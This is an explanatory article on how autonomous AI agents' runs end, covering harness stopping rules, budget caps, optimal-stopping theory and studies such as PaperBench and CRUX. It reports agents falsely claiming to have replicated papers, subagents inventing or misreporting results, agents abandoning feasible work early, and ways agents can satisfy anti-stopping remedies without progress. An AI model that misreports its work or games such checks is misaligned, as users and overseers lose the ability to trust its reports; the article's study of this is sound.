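# Stopping rules and budget limits for autonomous AI agents, and their effect on task completion and self-reporting

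## How an agent's run starts, proceeds and ends

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as web searches or computer commands, and reading the results. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, research questions and operate websites. An agent could in principle go on choosing actions forever. A stopping rule is any rule that ends its work, whether the agent follows it or the surrounding software enforces it. A budget limit is a stopping rule that caps a quantity such as the number of actions, the money spent or the time taken. A minimum-effort requirement sets a lower bound on the work, time or attempts before the agent may finish.

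The choice of stopping rule affects how many tasks agents complete. It may also affect how truthfully they describe their work, since an agent writes its account when it stops. A user who did not watch the run has little other evidence of what the agent did.

### One run, from instruction to report

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. To do anything beyond writing, the model issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a file or query a website. Separate software called the harness carries out the request, keeps the history of the run and can end the run. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees.

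Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives the example of a developer who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a request to correct code that fails its automated checks. The harness sends the model this instruction and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call that runs the tests, and the harness returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then uses tools to read auth.ts and the test file, edit auth.ts and run the tests again. All three pass, and the model writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Because this message contains no tool call, the harness ends the run and gives the developer the message and the cost.

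A step is one pass through this loop, in which the model chooses an action and receives its result, and a run is everything from the instruction to the final report. Anthropic counts four steps in the example, including the final message, which contains no action. Developers use the word "turn" in different ways. Anthropic uses it for a single pass, whereas *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses it for everything from the user's message to the agent's answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A "turn limit" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of turn it counts.

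The model has no memory between steps. As Bolin explains, the harness appends each result to the history and sends the enlarged history back to the model, so the input grows with every step. The input must fit within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, so many harnesses replace older messages with a summary when the window is nearly full. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness re-sends with every request. A stopping rule such as "do not finish until every test passes" can therefore be lost during a long run if it appears only in the first prompt.

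An agent can also delegate part of its task to a subagent, which is another agent with its own history. In Anthropic's harness, the main agent receives only the subagent's final response, so, much like the human user, it has to rely on a report of work it hasn't seen.

A model's habits in the loop, including when it stops and what it writes at that point, come from training. This training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

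### What the model controls and what the harness controls

The model chooses each action and its details, chooses when to stop requesting actions, and writes the report, but it does not execute anything itself. The harness can reject a request. The model then receives a rejection message as the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The harness also tracks steps and spending, and determines what counts as the end of the run.

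Harnesses differ in how they let a model end a run. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the model's output counts as final when it is text of the expected type and includes no tool calls, according to *Running agents*. This rule concerns only the form of the output, so it is satisfied by "I could not fix this", by "all three tests pass now", and by a message that is entirely wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a different convention in its testing software, Inspect. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes a harness that keeps the loop going until the model calls a "submit" tool. The harness works this way because models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then fail to call it, which would end the run under the no-tool-call rule. When this happens, Inspect's harness sends a message telling the model to carry on, or to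 submit if it believes it has completed the task. A developer can also configure the harness to score each submission and let the model try again after a wrong one, but the default is a single attempt.

A harness can also override the model's decision to stop. In Claude Code, the user can set a goal with a checkable condition. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of raising a web page's quality score to at least 90, with a cap of five tries. Each time the working model tries to finish, a second model checks the condition and sends it back to work until it meets the condition or reaches the cap. Anthropic says the purpose is to keep the working model from having to decide what is "good enough", because that decision can end the loop early. The second model is a verifier, meaning a test, program, model or person that checks, independently of the agent's own claim, whether the work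 is done.

Neither the no-tool-call rule nor the submit tool guarantees that a run will end. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, point out that an exit that depends on the model's output is not a deterministic bound, because the model might not produce that output. To guarantee that a run ends, the harness must limit iterations, time or spending, and the limit must cover the part of the program that repeats.

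### Five ways a run can end

| Ending | Who decides | Does the agent write a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | The agent, sometimes subject to a verifier | Yes, and it says the task is done |
| Admitted failure | The agent | Yes, and it says the task is not done |
| Question to the user | The agent | It writes a question, and the run may resume after the answer |
| Budget cut-off | The harness, at a limit that a person set | Usually not |
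| Crash | Nobody | No |

A completion claim is the agent's statement that the task, or a stated part of it, is done. A harness that checks only for the absence of a tool call cannot distinguish this claim from an admission of failure. Bolin says only that the closing message marks the work as complete "from the agent's perspective". Some harnesses do record one kind of unfinished run, the refusal, in which the model declines the request altogether. Anthropic gives refusals their own label, so a developer's program can detect them without interpreting the prose.

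Systems differ in whether a question to the user ends a run. In Codex, the message that ends the loop may be a follow-up question, so the same signal can mean either that the agent has finished or that it needs clarification. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, lists completed, failed and cancelled as terminal states of a task, and treats a need for further user input as an interruption. The edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* on the company's developer site treats human approval similarly, as a pause after which the same run resumes from where it stopped. The distinction only helps if somebody is there to answer, because in an unattended run a question leaves the task undone just as an admission of failure would.

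Reports most often go missing when a run hits its budget limit, as the auth.ts example shows. With a limit of two steps, the harness would have stopped the run after the model read the files but before it edited anything. With a limit of three, the model would have made the repair and the tests would have passed. But the closing message needs its own step in Anthropic's harness, so the run would have ended with an error code and no final response, and the record would have looked like a failure even though the code worked.

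When a limit cuts off a run, the harness determines what the user receives instead of a report. OpenAI's toolkit raises an error by default, but the developer can replace it with a ready-made message. OpenAI's sample text is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." The message is in the first person, but the model did not write it, and it doesn't include how far the work got. Inspect offers limits on time, messages, steps, tokens and cost. When a run reaches one of them, the harness scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that they could not recover the final output or the last tool result after a cut-off, although some of the work appeared complete. One forum post cannot establish how common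 this is.

Cut-offs can also be inexact. Anthropic's harness can count the cost of a response only when it arrives, so spending can exceed the cap by that cost plus whatever any running subagents spend before they stop. Inspect's standard agent stops by default when its history fills the context window, even if no one chose that length as a budget.

A crash ends a run without anyone deciding to stop it. A tool may hang, the model may produce a request that the software cannot parse, or the session itself may fail. After a session crash, Anthropic's harness emits an error record whose cost fields may read zero, so even the amount of work done can be unclear. The user can also interrupt a run by hand. As with a cut-off, the agent does not get to choose its final message.

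### Two ways to stop at the wrong time

Premature abandonment is ending a run when further work would have been worthwhile. For example, an agent might read the three test failures, report that the code "appears to have deeper problems" and stop, when one more look at the file would have revealed a misspelt name. An agent is in an endless search when it continues after further work has stopped being worthwhile, such as by making the same ineffective edit for the fortieth time. UK AISI recommends limits for this second situation, in which a model is "stuck" on a task with no realistic prospect of completing it.

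Both definitions weigh the expected benefit of more work against the resources it would use, so they don't depend only on whether the task is done. If the tests can pass only with a password the agent cannot get, stopping after a few steps is correct even though the tests still fail. An agent that has fixed the bug but keeps rearranging working code is searching endlessly, even though the task is finished. Vague instructions make this more likely. Anthropic notes that without limits an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long, because it has no clear end point.

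The harness, like the agent, can make either error. A two-step cap on the auth.ts task would be premature abandonment by the harness, whatever the model was about to do. Reducing one error also tends to increase the other. A tighter cap cuts short hopeless runs but also some promising ones, while a minimum-effort requirement extends runs that would have stopped too soon but also some that had nothing left to find.

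### What the agent reports and what is true

When a run does end with a report, the report can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment, and separates it from anything the agent writes. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the auth.ts task the possibilities are these:

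| | Report says done | Report says not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | Accurate success: the bug is gone and the developer knows it | Understated success: the bug is gone, but the developer goes looking for it |
| **Task not done** | **MISLEADING: the bug remains and the developer believes it is gone** | Honest failure: the bug remains and the developer knows it |

Both the understated success and the false completion claim are errors, but the false claim can do more harm. A developer who reads "not done" will probably check the code and find that it works. "Done" doesn't prompt the developer to check, so they may release the faulty code or build on it.

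Overclaiming, a related idea, means reporting work or a level of completion that the record of the run contradicts, whatever the intent. For example, an agent overclaims if it writes that all three tests pass when the last output in its history shows one failure. If the tests did pass but were too weak to catch the bug, the completion claim is false, but the agent has not overclaimed because the record does not contradict it. An agent can even overclaim about a finished task, by describing a check that it never ran on code that works. Researchers who measure how often reports are wrong therefore have to say whether they compare the reports with the outcome or with the record.

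The outcome of a run needs to be checked carefully. According to Anthropic, WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use web browsers, checks whether an order exists in the shop's own system, because a confirmation page might appear without one. A check can also be too strict. In one simulated booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test as written, though Anthropic thought it had found a better solution for the customer.

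Runs that are cut off or crash usually can't be placed in the table, because there is no report to compare. In runs with subagents, a subagent may falsely report that it has fixed its part of the code. That claim enters the main agent's history like any other result, and the main agent may repeat it to the user if nothing else in the history contradicts it.

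## When one more step is worth its cost

Whether a run ended too early or too late depends on what one more step would probably have achieved. The agent has to judge this while still unsure whether it can solve the task at all. A small model makes the trade-off exact, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements of real agents.

### A task that may be impossible

Suppose a task is solvable with probability p. If it is solvable, each step succeeds with probability h, regardless of earlier steps; otherwise, every step fails. Success is worth V to the user, a step costs c, and a failed run is worth nothing. The agent recognises success immediately and stops.

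Every failed step is some evidence that the task is impossible. A run of n failures can come about in two ways: the task was solvable and the agent was unlucky, which has probability p(1 − h)ⁿ, or the task was impossible, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is solvable after n failures is the first of these divided by their sum:

q(n) = p(1 − h)ⁿ / [p(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − p]

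The next step then succeeds with probability q(n)·h, so its expected value is q(n)·h·V. The agent should stop when this falls below c.

In this model, the agent can decide whether to continue by judging only the next step. Each failure lowers q(n) while h, V and c stay the same, so every step is worth less than the one before. Once the next step is worth less than c, so are all the later ones. Mathematicians call a stopping problem with this property monotone. According to the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, looking one stage ahead is optimal in monotone problems that have a last stage, and under some further conditions in those that have none. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* (2017) traces early use of this idea to Chow and Robbins in the 1960s.

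### A worked example

Suppose a task has a probability p = 0.6 of being solvable, each step completes a solvable task with probability h = 0.05, completion is worth V = $50, and a step costs c = $0.50. The first step is then worth $1.50 on average. A step is worth exactly its cost when q(n), the probability that the task is solvable after n failed steps, is 0.2. After 34 failures, q(n) is 0.208 and the next step is worth 52 cents. After 35, q(n) is 0.199 and the next step is worth slightly less than 50 cents, so the agent should stop.

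| Step limit | Tasks completed | Average steps used | Average cost | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32% | 12.4 | $6.2 | $9.9 |
| 35 | 50% | 24.0 | $12.0 | $13.0 |
| 100 | 60% | 51.9 | $26.0 | $3.9 |

The share of tasks completed can only rise with the step limit, so comparing agents on completion alone favours the longest runs. Raising the limit from 35 to 100 steps completes about ten more tasks per hundred, which is worth $4.80 per task but costs $13.96. At a limit of 120 steps, the agent loses money on average.

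Solving for n gives the rule in another form, which applies whenever hV is greater than c. The agent stops at the first n for which

(1 − h)ⁿ < (1 − p)c / [p(hV − c)]

Because n is an exponent, the number of steps worth taking grows slowly with the value of success. Doubling that value from $50 to $100 raises the stopping point from 51 failures to 70.

The agent also needs an accurate estimate of p. If p is 0.6 but the agent estimates it at 0.3, it stops after 11 failures, completes about 26% of tasks and earns $8.1 per task instead of $13.0. A minimum-effort requirement of 35 steps would recover the whole loss. But if the agent's estimate of 0.3 were correct, the same requirement would turn an average gain of $1.3 into a loss of $2.2.

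A budget limit corrects the opposite mistake, which is continuing too long. An agent that estimates p at 0.9 continues through 70 failures and earns $9.3 per task. A limit of 35 steps would bring its earnings back to $13.0 per task.

### Weighing evidence during a run

Statisticians faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when the US Navy was comparing types of ammunition. A naval officer objected to tests with a fixed number of rounds, because an experienced observer might see after a few hundred that one type was clearly better. The economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman could not solve the problem and described it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

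*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test in which the observer decides after each observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or collect more data. The decision depends on the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. The observer continues while the ratio lies between two bounds. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

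In the worked example, the two hypotheses are that the task is solvable and that it is impossible. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.95, and the agent gives up when the ratio drops below one sixth, which happens at the 35th failure. Only the lower bound matters, because a single success proves the task was solvable. Wald derived his bounds from the error rates the observer will tolerate, whereas the bound of one sixth is calculated from p, h, V and c.

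If the agent sees only plain failures, this test is the same as a fixed limit of 35 steps. But real runs produce more informative evidence. Suppose the agent finds that a file it needs is missing, and that this happens ten times as often on impossible tasks as on solvable ones. That observation lowers the ratio as much as 45 plain failures. Unlike a fixed limit, a rule that responds to evidence can end a hopeless run early and let a promising one continue.

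### Choosing among several options

An agent usually also has to choose what to try next, such as which of several possible causes of a bug to investigate. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved an abstract version of this choice that he called Pandora's problem. Pandora faces several closed boxes and knows only the probability distribution of the reward in each. She pays a fee for each box she opens, and when she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found.

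Weitzman assigned each box a reservation price, the sure reward z at which Pandora would be indifferent between taking z and opening the box with z still available. If rewards don't lose value with delay, z is set so that the fee for opening the box equals the average amount by which its reward exceeds z, counting zero when it does not. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so she never has to compare sequences of openings.

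The best option to try first can be the one worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Under Weitzman's formula, omega's reservation price is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8.

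Opening omega first makes sense because a success ends the search and saves the cost of alpha, while alpha remains available if omega fails. For a similar pair of boxes, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) points out that a searcher who opens the safer box first will open the riskier one next, whatever the first contained.

When every option leads to the same reward R, an option's reservation price is R − c/p, where p is now its probability of success. The searcher should start with the option that has the highest probability of success per dollar, so a $1 fix with a 10% chance comes before a $5 fix with a 40% chance. The stopping formula for the worked example also follows from this expression. The next step is a box with success probability q(n)·h, and its reservation price is negative exactly when q(n)·h·V is less than c.

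A binding budget can change this ordering. For example, if the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. Weitzman also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others and that Pandora cannot abandon a box halfway. Neither assumption holds for an agent debugging a program, because one failed fix often rules out several others and the agent can drop a line of work at any step.

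### Continuing or starting again

An agent can also abandon a run and start over. In the worked example this would be pointless, because a new run has the same chance per step as the old one. Restarting helps when some runs go wrong and don't recover. Suppose half of all runs finish at the tenth step and the other half follow a false lead forever. Without restarts, the agent completes half its tasks, but if it restarts whenever a run hasn't finished after ten steps, it completes all of them, in 20 steps on average.

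Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman analysed restarts in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomised program that takes an unpredictable time to halt but always gives a correct answer when it does. If the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to restart every unfinished run after the same time t. The right t minimises the average time spent per run divided by the probability that a run finishes within t.

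"Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms" proposes a fixed schedule of run lengths for when the distribution of run times is unknown. The schedule begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, and an agent's developer might set each unit to ten steps. Each length appears about twice as often as the next longer one, so the schedule spends roughly equal total time on every length. Its expected total time exceeds that of the best fixed cut-off by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best time. Without knowledge of the distribution, no schedule can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. A random schedule achieves the same guarantee if it draws each run length t with probability proportional to 1/t² and repeats until a run finishes.

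These results only partly apply to agents. A Las Vegas algorithm that halts has succeeded, whereas an agent can halt with a false completion claim. The theory also treats runs as independent, but a model may make the same wrong assumption every time it reads an instruction. A restart may also discard useful knowledge, such as where the relevant code is. Finally, the schedule has no rule for giving up, so it continues forever on an impossible task. The formula for q(n) can determine when to give up if n counts whole runs, h is the chance that one run succeeds, and c is the cost of a run.

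### Recent rules that take cost into account

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of resources, such as training a machine-learning system. A statistical model uses the trials so far to predict the results of untried settings. One trial therefore changes the predictions for many other settings, which Weitzman's rule does not allow for.

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, adapted his rule to this setting. They recalculate the reservation prices after each trial and stop when no untried setting offers an expected improvement worth its cost. The user has to state an exchange rate between improvement and cost. For example, someone who would spend 1,000 seconds to gain 0.01 in accuracy values each second at 0.00001 in accuracy.

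Xie and colleagues proved that, with either of two methods for choosing the next trial, the rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first trial, counting both the cost of the trials and the shortfall from the best possible setting. The guarantee is modest, but many of the other combinations they tested failed to meet it in practice. On a benchmark of 35 tuning tasks, their rule was competitive on around 75%. It stopped further from the best possible time on two of three image-recognition datasets, probably because the statistical model fitted them poorly.

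Early in a search, the statistical model's estimates fluctuate so much that they can trigger a stop by accident, so in these experiments Xie and colleagues barred every stopping rule from acting during the first 20 trials. They also showed that multiplying all costs by a suitable factor keeps average spending within a budget. A single search can still exceed that budget, so a strict limit also needs a hard cap.

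Work on language-model agents has so far dealt more with where to spend effort than with when to stop. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a fixed number of tokens among competing research plans. One agent writes the plans and arranges them in a tree, and another carries them out. The system explores early, while there is still time to use what it learns, and concentrates on what has worked as the budget runs down. It chooses between tested branches with probability proportional to each branch's average score raised to a power, which is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget remaining, up to a maximum of 10. If two branches score 0.8 and 0.4, the system chooses the better one two thirds of the time at the start and 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget remains.

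Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a system that keeps refining a single line of work. Both had 1.5 million tokens per task. On 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist scored 0.77 on average with 13 attempts, and AutoResearch scored 0.70 with 27. Each system ran only one search per task, and without the task that showed the largest gain, the scores are 0.75 and 0.73. In a separate test on six programming tasks with three searches each, both systems scored 0.436, but PrimeScientist made 21.6 attempts on average and AutoResearch made 28.4. PrimeScientist's fewer attempts did not reduce its token use, because planning took 38% of its tokens.

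The comparison most relevant to budgets varied only the power. Across six tasks, the average score was 0.537 when the power depended on the remaining budget and 0.507 with the best fixed setting. This gap could be due to chance, since the adaptive version had three searches per task and each fixed version had two. Yu and colleagues list stopping as an available action in their formal description of the problem, but their search algorithm has no rule for stopping while tokens remain, so the results don't show whether the last 100,000 tokens were worth using.

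### Where the model fails for real agents

Real agents do not know h, and an error in either direction can make them stop too soon. In the worked example, the agent should stop after 35 failures. If it estimates h at 0.02, it stops after 21, because each step hardly seems worth its cost. If it estimates h at 0.10, it stops after 25, because it treats each failure as stronger evidence than it is.

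The one-step rule can still hold when h is uncertain. If h varies between tasks but stays constant within each task, each failure makes a low h more likely, so later steps are still worth less than earlier ones.

The one-step rule fails when the chance of success rises during the run. Suppose an agent has to read code for ten steps before any repair can work, and each step after that succeeds as in the worked example. The first step has no chance of success, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never starts. Reading for ten steps and then making up to 35 attempts would earn $8.0 on average, but the agent would have to look at least 16 steps ahead to see that starting is worthwhile. A minimum-effort requirement would get it through the reading without that foresight.

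Failures can also depend on one another. An agent that makes the same ineffective edit 40 times learns little after the first attempt. Counting these as 40 independent failures would make the task look almost certainly impossible, even though the agent has ruled out only one approach.

The most important assumption for self-reporting is that the agent recognises success. Suppose that in the worked example each step also has a 2% chance of producing a false success, on solvable and impossible tasks alike, and that the agent stops at the first apparent success. With a limit of 35 steps, it actually completes 39% of tasks instead of 50%, and 48% of its completion claims are false. The false share is 43% with a limit of 15 steps and 55% with a limit of 100. Longer runs give the agent more chances to mistake failure for success, and on an impossible task every apparent success is a mistake. These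 percentages depend on the assumed 2%, but they show how a stopping rule could change the accuracy of an agent's reports without changing its honesty.

A reliable verifier would remove this error. PrimeScientist relies on one. Its planning agent receives a score for each attempt, with instructions that say the agent doing the work "often claims success" and that the planner should trust the score instead. On the AI research tasks, that score comes from comparing the agent's conclusions with previously published findings. An open question has no published findings to compare against, so an agent working on one has only a weaker check, or none, for deciding when to stop.

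## Stopping too early, and minimum-effort requirements

An agent that finishes with most of its budget unspent may still have stopped at the right time, if the remaining work was not worth the extra spending. The clearest way to find out is to make the same model continue and see whether its results improve. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tried this with three models. Two did much better when they could not finish early, and one did worse.

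### Blocking early finishes in PaperBench

In PaperBench, an agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its results. The test covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference, and replicating one takes a human expert at least several days. A language model grades the code against a detailed list of requirements, which Starace and colleagues wrote with one of each paper's authors. The score is the share of requirements that the code meets, weighted by importance.

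In the main experiment, a model could work for up to 12 hours but could stop at any time. Starace and colleagues observed that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet "frequently finished early", though they based this on reading several logs and did not measure a rate. The models that finished early claimed either that they had replicated the whole paper or that they had hit a problem they could not solve. Their average scores ranged from 2.6% to 13.2%, so the claims of full replication must almost always have been false, and the agents that made them abandoned feasible work.

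Starace and colleagues then tested three models in a second harness, IterativeAgent. It removed the model's ability to end the run, so every run used all the available time. Its prompts encouraged the model to work in small pieces, and if the model replied without a tool call, the harness added a message prompting it to continue.

| Model | Score when it could finish early | Score with IterativeAgent |
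|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The gains for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are large, but IterativeAgent changed both the prompts and the models' ability to finish early, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. Claude's score probably fell because of the prompts. It was the only model that had not often finished early, so it had little to gain from a longer run, and Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had blocked early finishing but kept the original prompts, but they did not test this.

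Most of the extra time added little to the score. When Starace and colleagues gave o1 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%. When they graded snapshots of its work on a few of the papers, the score mostly levelled off after the first hour. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) later capped both kinds of PaperBench agent at one hour for this reason. A one-hour minimum might therefore have provided much of the benefit of a 12-hour one, which cost about $400 in API credit per paper.

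The tasks still left plenty of room for higher scores. Starace and colleagues recruited people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs, and these recruits overtook o1 after about 24 hours. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Stopping can therefore be premature for a person but reasonable for an agent on the same task, because the value of another hour depends on what each can do with it.

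### Six days and $3,000 for one research question

The PaperBench models date from late 2024 and early 2025, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed early stopping in a much newer model, despite adding a rule against it. Their study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, is part of CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, open-ended tasks.

The study used a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, so it cannot find the answer online. The paper's own authors, who have already spent months on the question, grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference. One question, called Personas, was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other, called TabPFN, was how to detect when a certain kind of model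 for tabular data has become inaccurate on new data.

For each question, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 five days (later extended to six), $3,000 of API credit and a separate allowance for GPU experiments. The agent worked in an open-source harness called OpenClaw and could check its remaining time, money and computing allowance at any moment.

In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues set up a 48-hour "gate" during which the agent was supposed to explore and could not start writing the paper. A subagent could override the gate if it judged the exploration sufficient.

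The gate did not solve the problem. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but once the first produced some basic positive results, it disregarded the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this inference "a huge leap".

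A reviewing subagent assessed the drafts throughout both runs and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach. Shortly before the original deadline, both agents submitted drafts with reports that rated the work a "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues then granted the extra day. The Personas agent used it for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. By the end, the Personas agent had used just over a third of its API budget, and the TabPFN agent had used 41%.

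The original authors rejected both papers, scoring Personas 2 out of 6 and TabPFN 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. The agents had completed the engineering work on their own, including hundreds of experiments.

Unlike the agents in PaperBench, these agents did not falsely claim success when they stopped early. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case.

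To test whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and API budget. This time, whenever the agent stopped before exhausting any of its budgets, another copy of the model reviewed the draft and an outer loop sent the agent back to work with the review.

GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution. The few hundred dollars left for writing paid for only a couple of drafts. The final draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no novel contribution, although the agent did find and use a dataset with real rather than artificial changes over time or place. The outer loop got the agent to use up its API budget but did not produce a better answer to the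 question.

Kirgis and colleagues believe that more time would have produced "a longer paper with the same central limitations". They point out that the Claude agents did not use the resources they had, that the reviewers objected to the quality of the experiments rather than their number, and that the original authors had helped set the computing budgets. The unproductive extra day fits this view, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test a run of several weeks.

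If they are right, the unspent money is weak evidence that the agents stopped too early, because another $1,000 spent on more caveats and checks would have been wasted. The more serious mistake came earlier, when the agents gave up promising ideas after weak tests and kept working on poorer ones. Agents can therefore abandon their best options on the first day of a six-day run.

The study covers only five runs: two pilots, the two main runs and the GPT-5.6 Sol run. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected their interpretation.

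In a larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs of a similar weakness. They ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks drawn from published science. Each of the 800 runs ended when the agent committed a final report or exhausted its budget, after 92 steps on average. An AI judge sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Fei and colleagues concluded that agents do not reliably check their output against their findings, revise it when it fails the check, or question their approach. An agent with this weakness has a poor basis for deciding that its work is finished. But Fei and colleagues are less confident about the patterns that involve such judgements, because human annotators found it hardest to agree on them.

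### Ways to keep an agent working

Developers use five main remedies for early stopping. All of them target the agent's decision to finish, and an agent can satisfy each one without getting closer to a solution.

| Remedy | What triggers it | What the agent can still do | How the agent can satisfy it without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to stop | The model's own recall of the instruction | End the run at any step | Declare its plan complete |
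| Minimum time or attempts | An attempt to finish, or to move to the next stage, too soon | Choose any other action | Wait, or make cheap attempts |
| No finish action | Nothing: it applies throughout the run | Choose any action except ending the run | Make trivial changes until the budget runs out |
| "Continue" message | A reply with no tool call, or an attempt to finish | Try to finish again | Make one token tool call after each message |
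| Outer loop with a goal check | The end of a run whose goal is unmet | End each run, but not the series | Satisfy the check without doing the task |

#### Instructions

Telling an agent not to stop is the easiest remedy for stopping too early, but also the easiest for the agent to evade. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose prompt for exploring data includes the rule "DO NOT STOP". The agent first writes a to-do list and must then keep making tool calls until it has completed the list. It may hand back control only through a separate tool that reports to the user. But because the agent writes the list and ticks off the items itself, it can follow the rule and still stop early by planning too little or ticking off an item too soon.

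*ENVOPT* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) uses more elaborate instructions. In this system, one agent reorganises another agent's files and tools to make that agent cheaper to run. The first agent's prompts include "do not stop early" and tell it to treat a single improvement as the start of the work. Some add that the work should take "hours, not minutes". The prompts also describe the budget as "a ceiling, not a target", so that the agent does not spend money just to comply.

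On a set of data-engineering tasks, the agent's four sessions lasted between 5.9 and 6.5 hours, close to the limit of about seven. On a set of office tasks, six sessions lasted between 1.1 and 5.2 hours. There were no matching sessions without the instruction, so it's unclear from these times whether the instruction had any effect.

Instructions also have to make clear what counts as stopping. One of the ENVOPT prompts forbids the agent to create even a draft of REPORT.md, because the harness ends the session as soon as that file appears, leaving the rest of the budget unused.

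*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a related problem with an agent that designed image-recognition models over about ten weeks. Early in the project, the agent sometimes declared its turn finished after submitting a training job, before there was any result to read. Safdar and Saadeldin let it stop at that point but added a small program that prompted it again when the job ended. In ENVOPT, nothing would have prompted the agent again and the work would have been lost, so the prompts tell it never to end its turn in order to wait.

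#### Minimum time or attempts

A harness can enforce a minimum by blocking the agent from finishing until it has worked for a certain time or made a certain number of attempts. In the CRUX study, the gate restricted when the agent could start writing but did not require it to keep several ideas open. An agent could therefore settle on one idea after five hours and still be working on it when the gate opened. The agent could also start writing early if a subagent approved, so a lenient subagent could waive the requirement.

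A minimum number of attempts prevents an agent from meeting the requirement just by waiting. But the agent can still repeat a failed attempt with a trivial change, so the developer has to define what counts as a new attempt. The 20-trial minimum that Xie and colleagues used in Bayesian optimisation works well partly because every trial tests a setting and returns a score, whereas a research agent's attempt may be a test too small to show anything.

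Developers can also require agents to complete a particular stage of work. In the study by Fei and colleagues, every agent had to finish by checking and reviewing its own report. Failures to check and revise were still central to what went wrong, so requiring a review does not guarantee that it will be effective.

#### Removing the finish action

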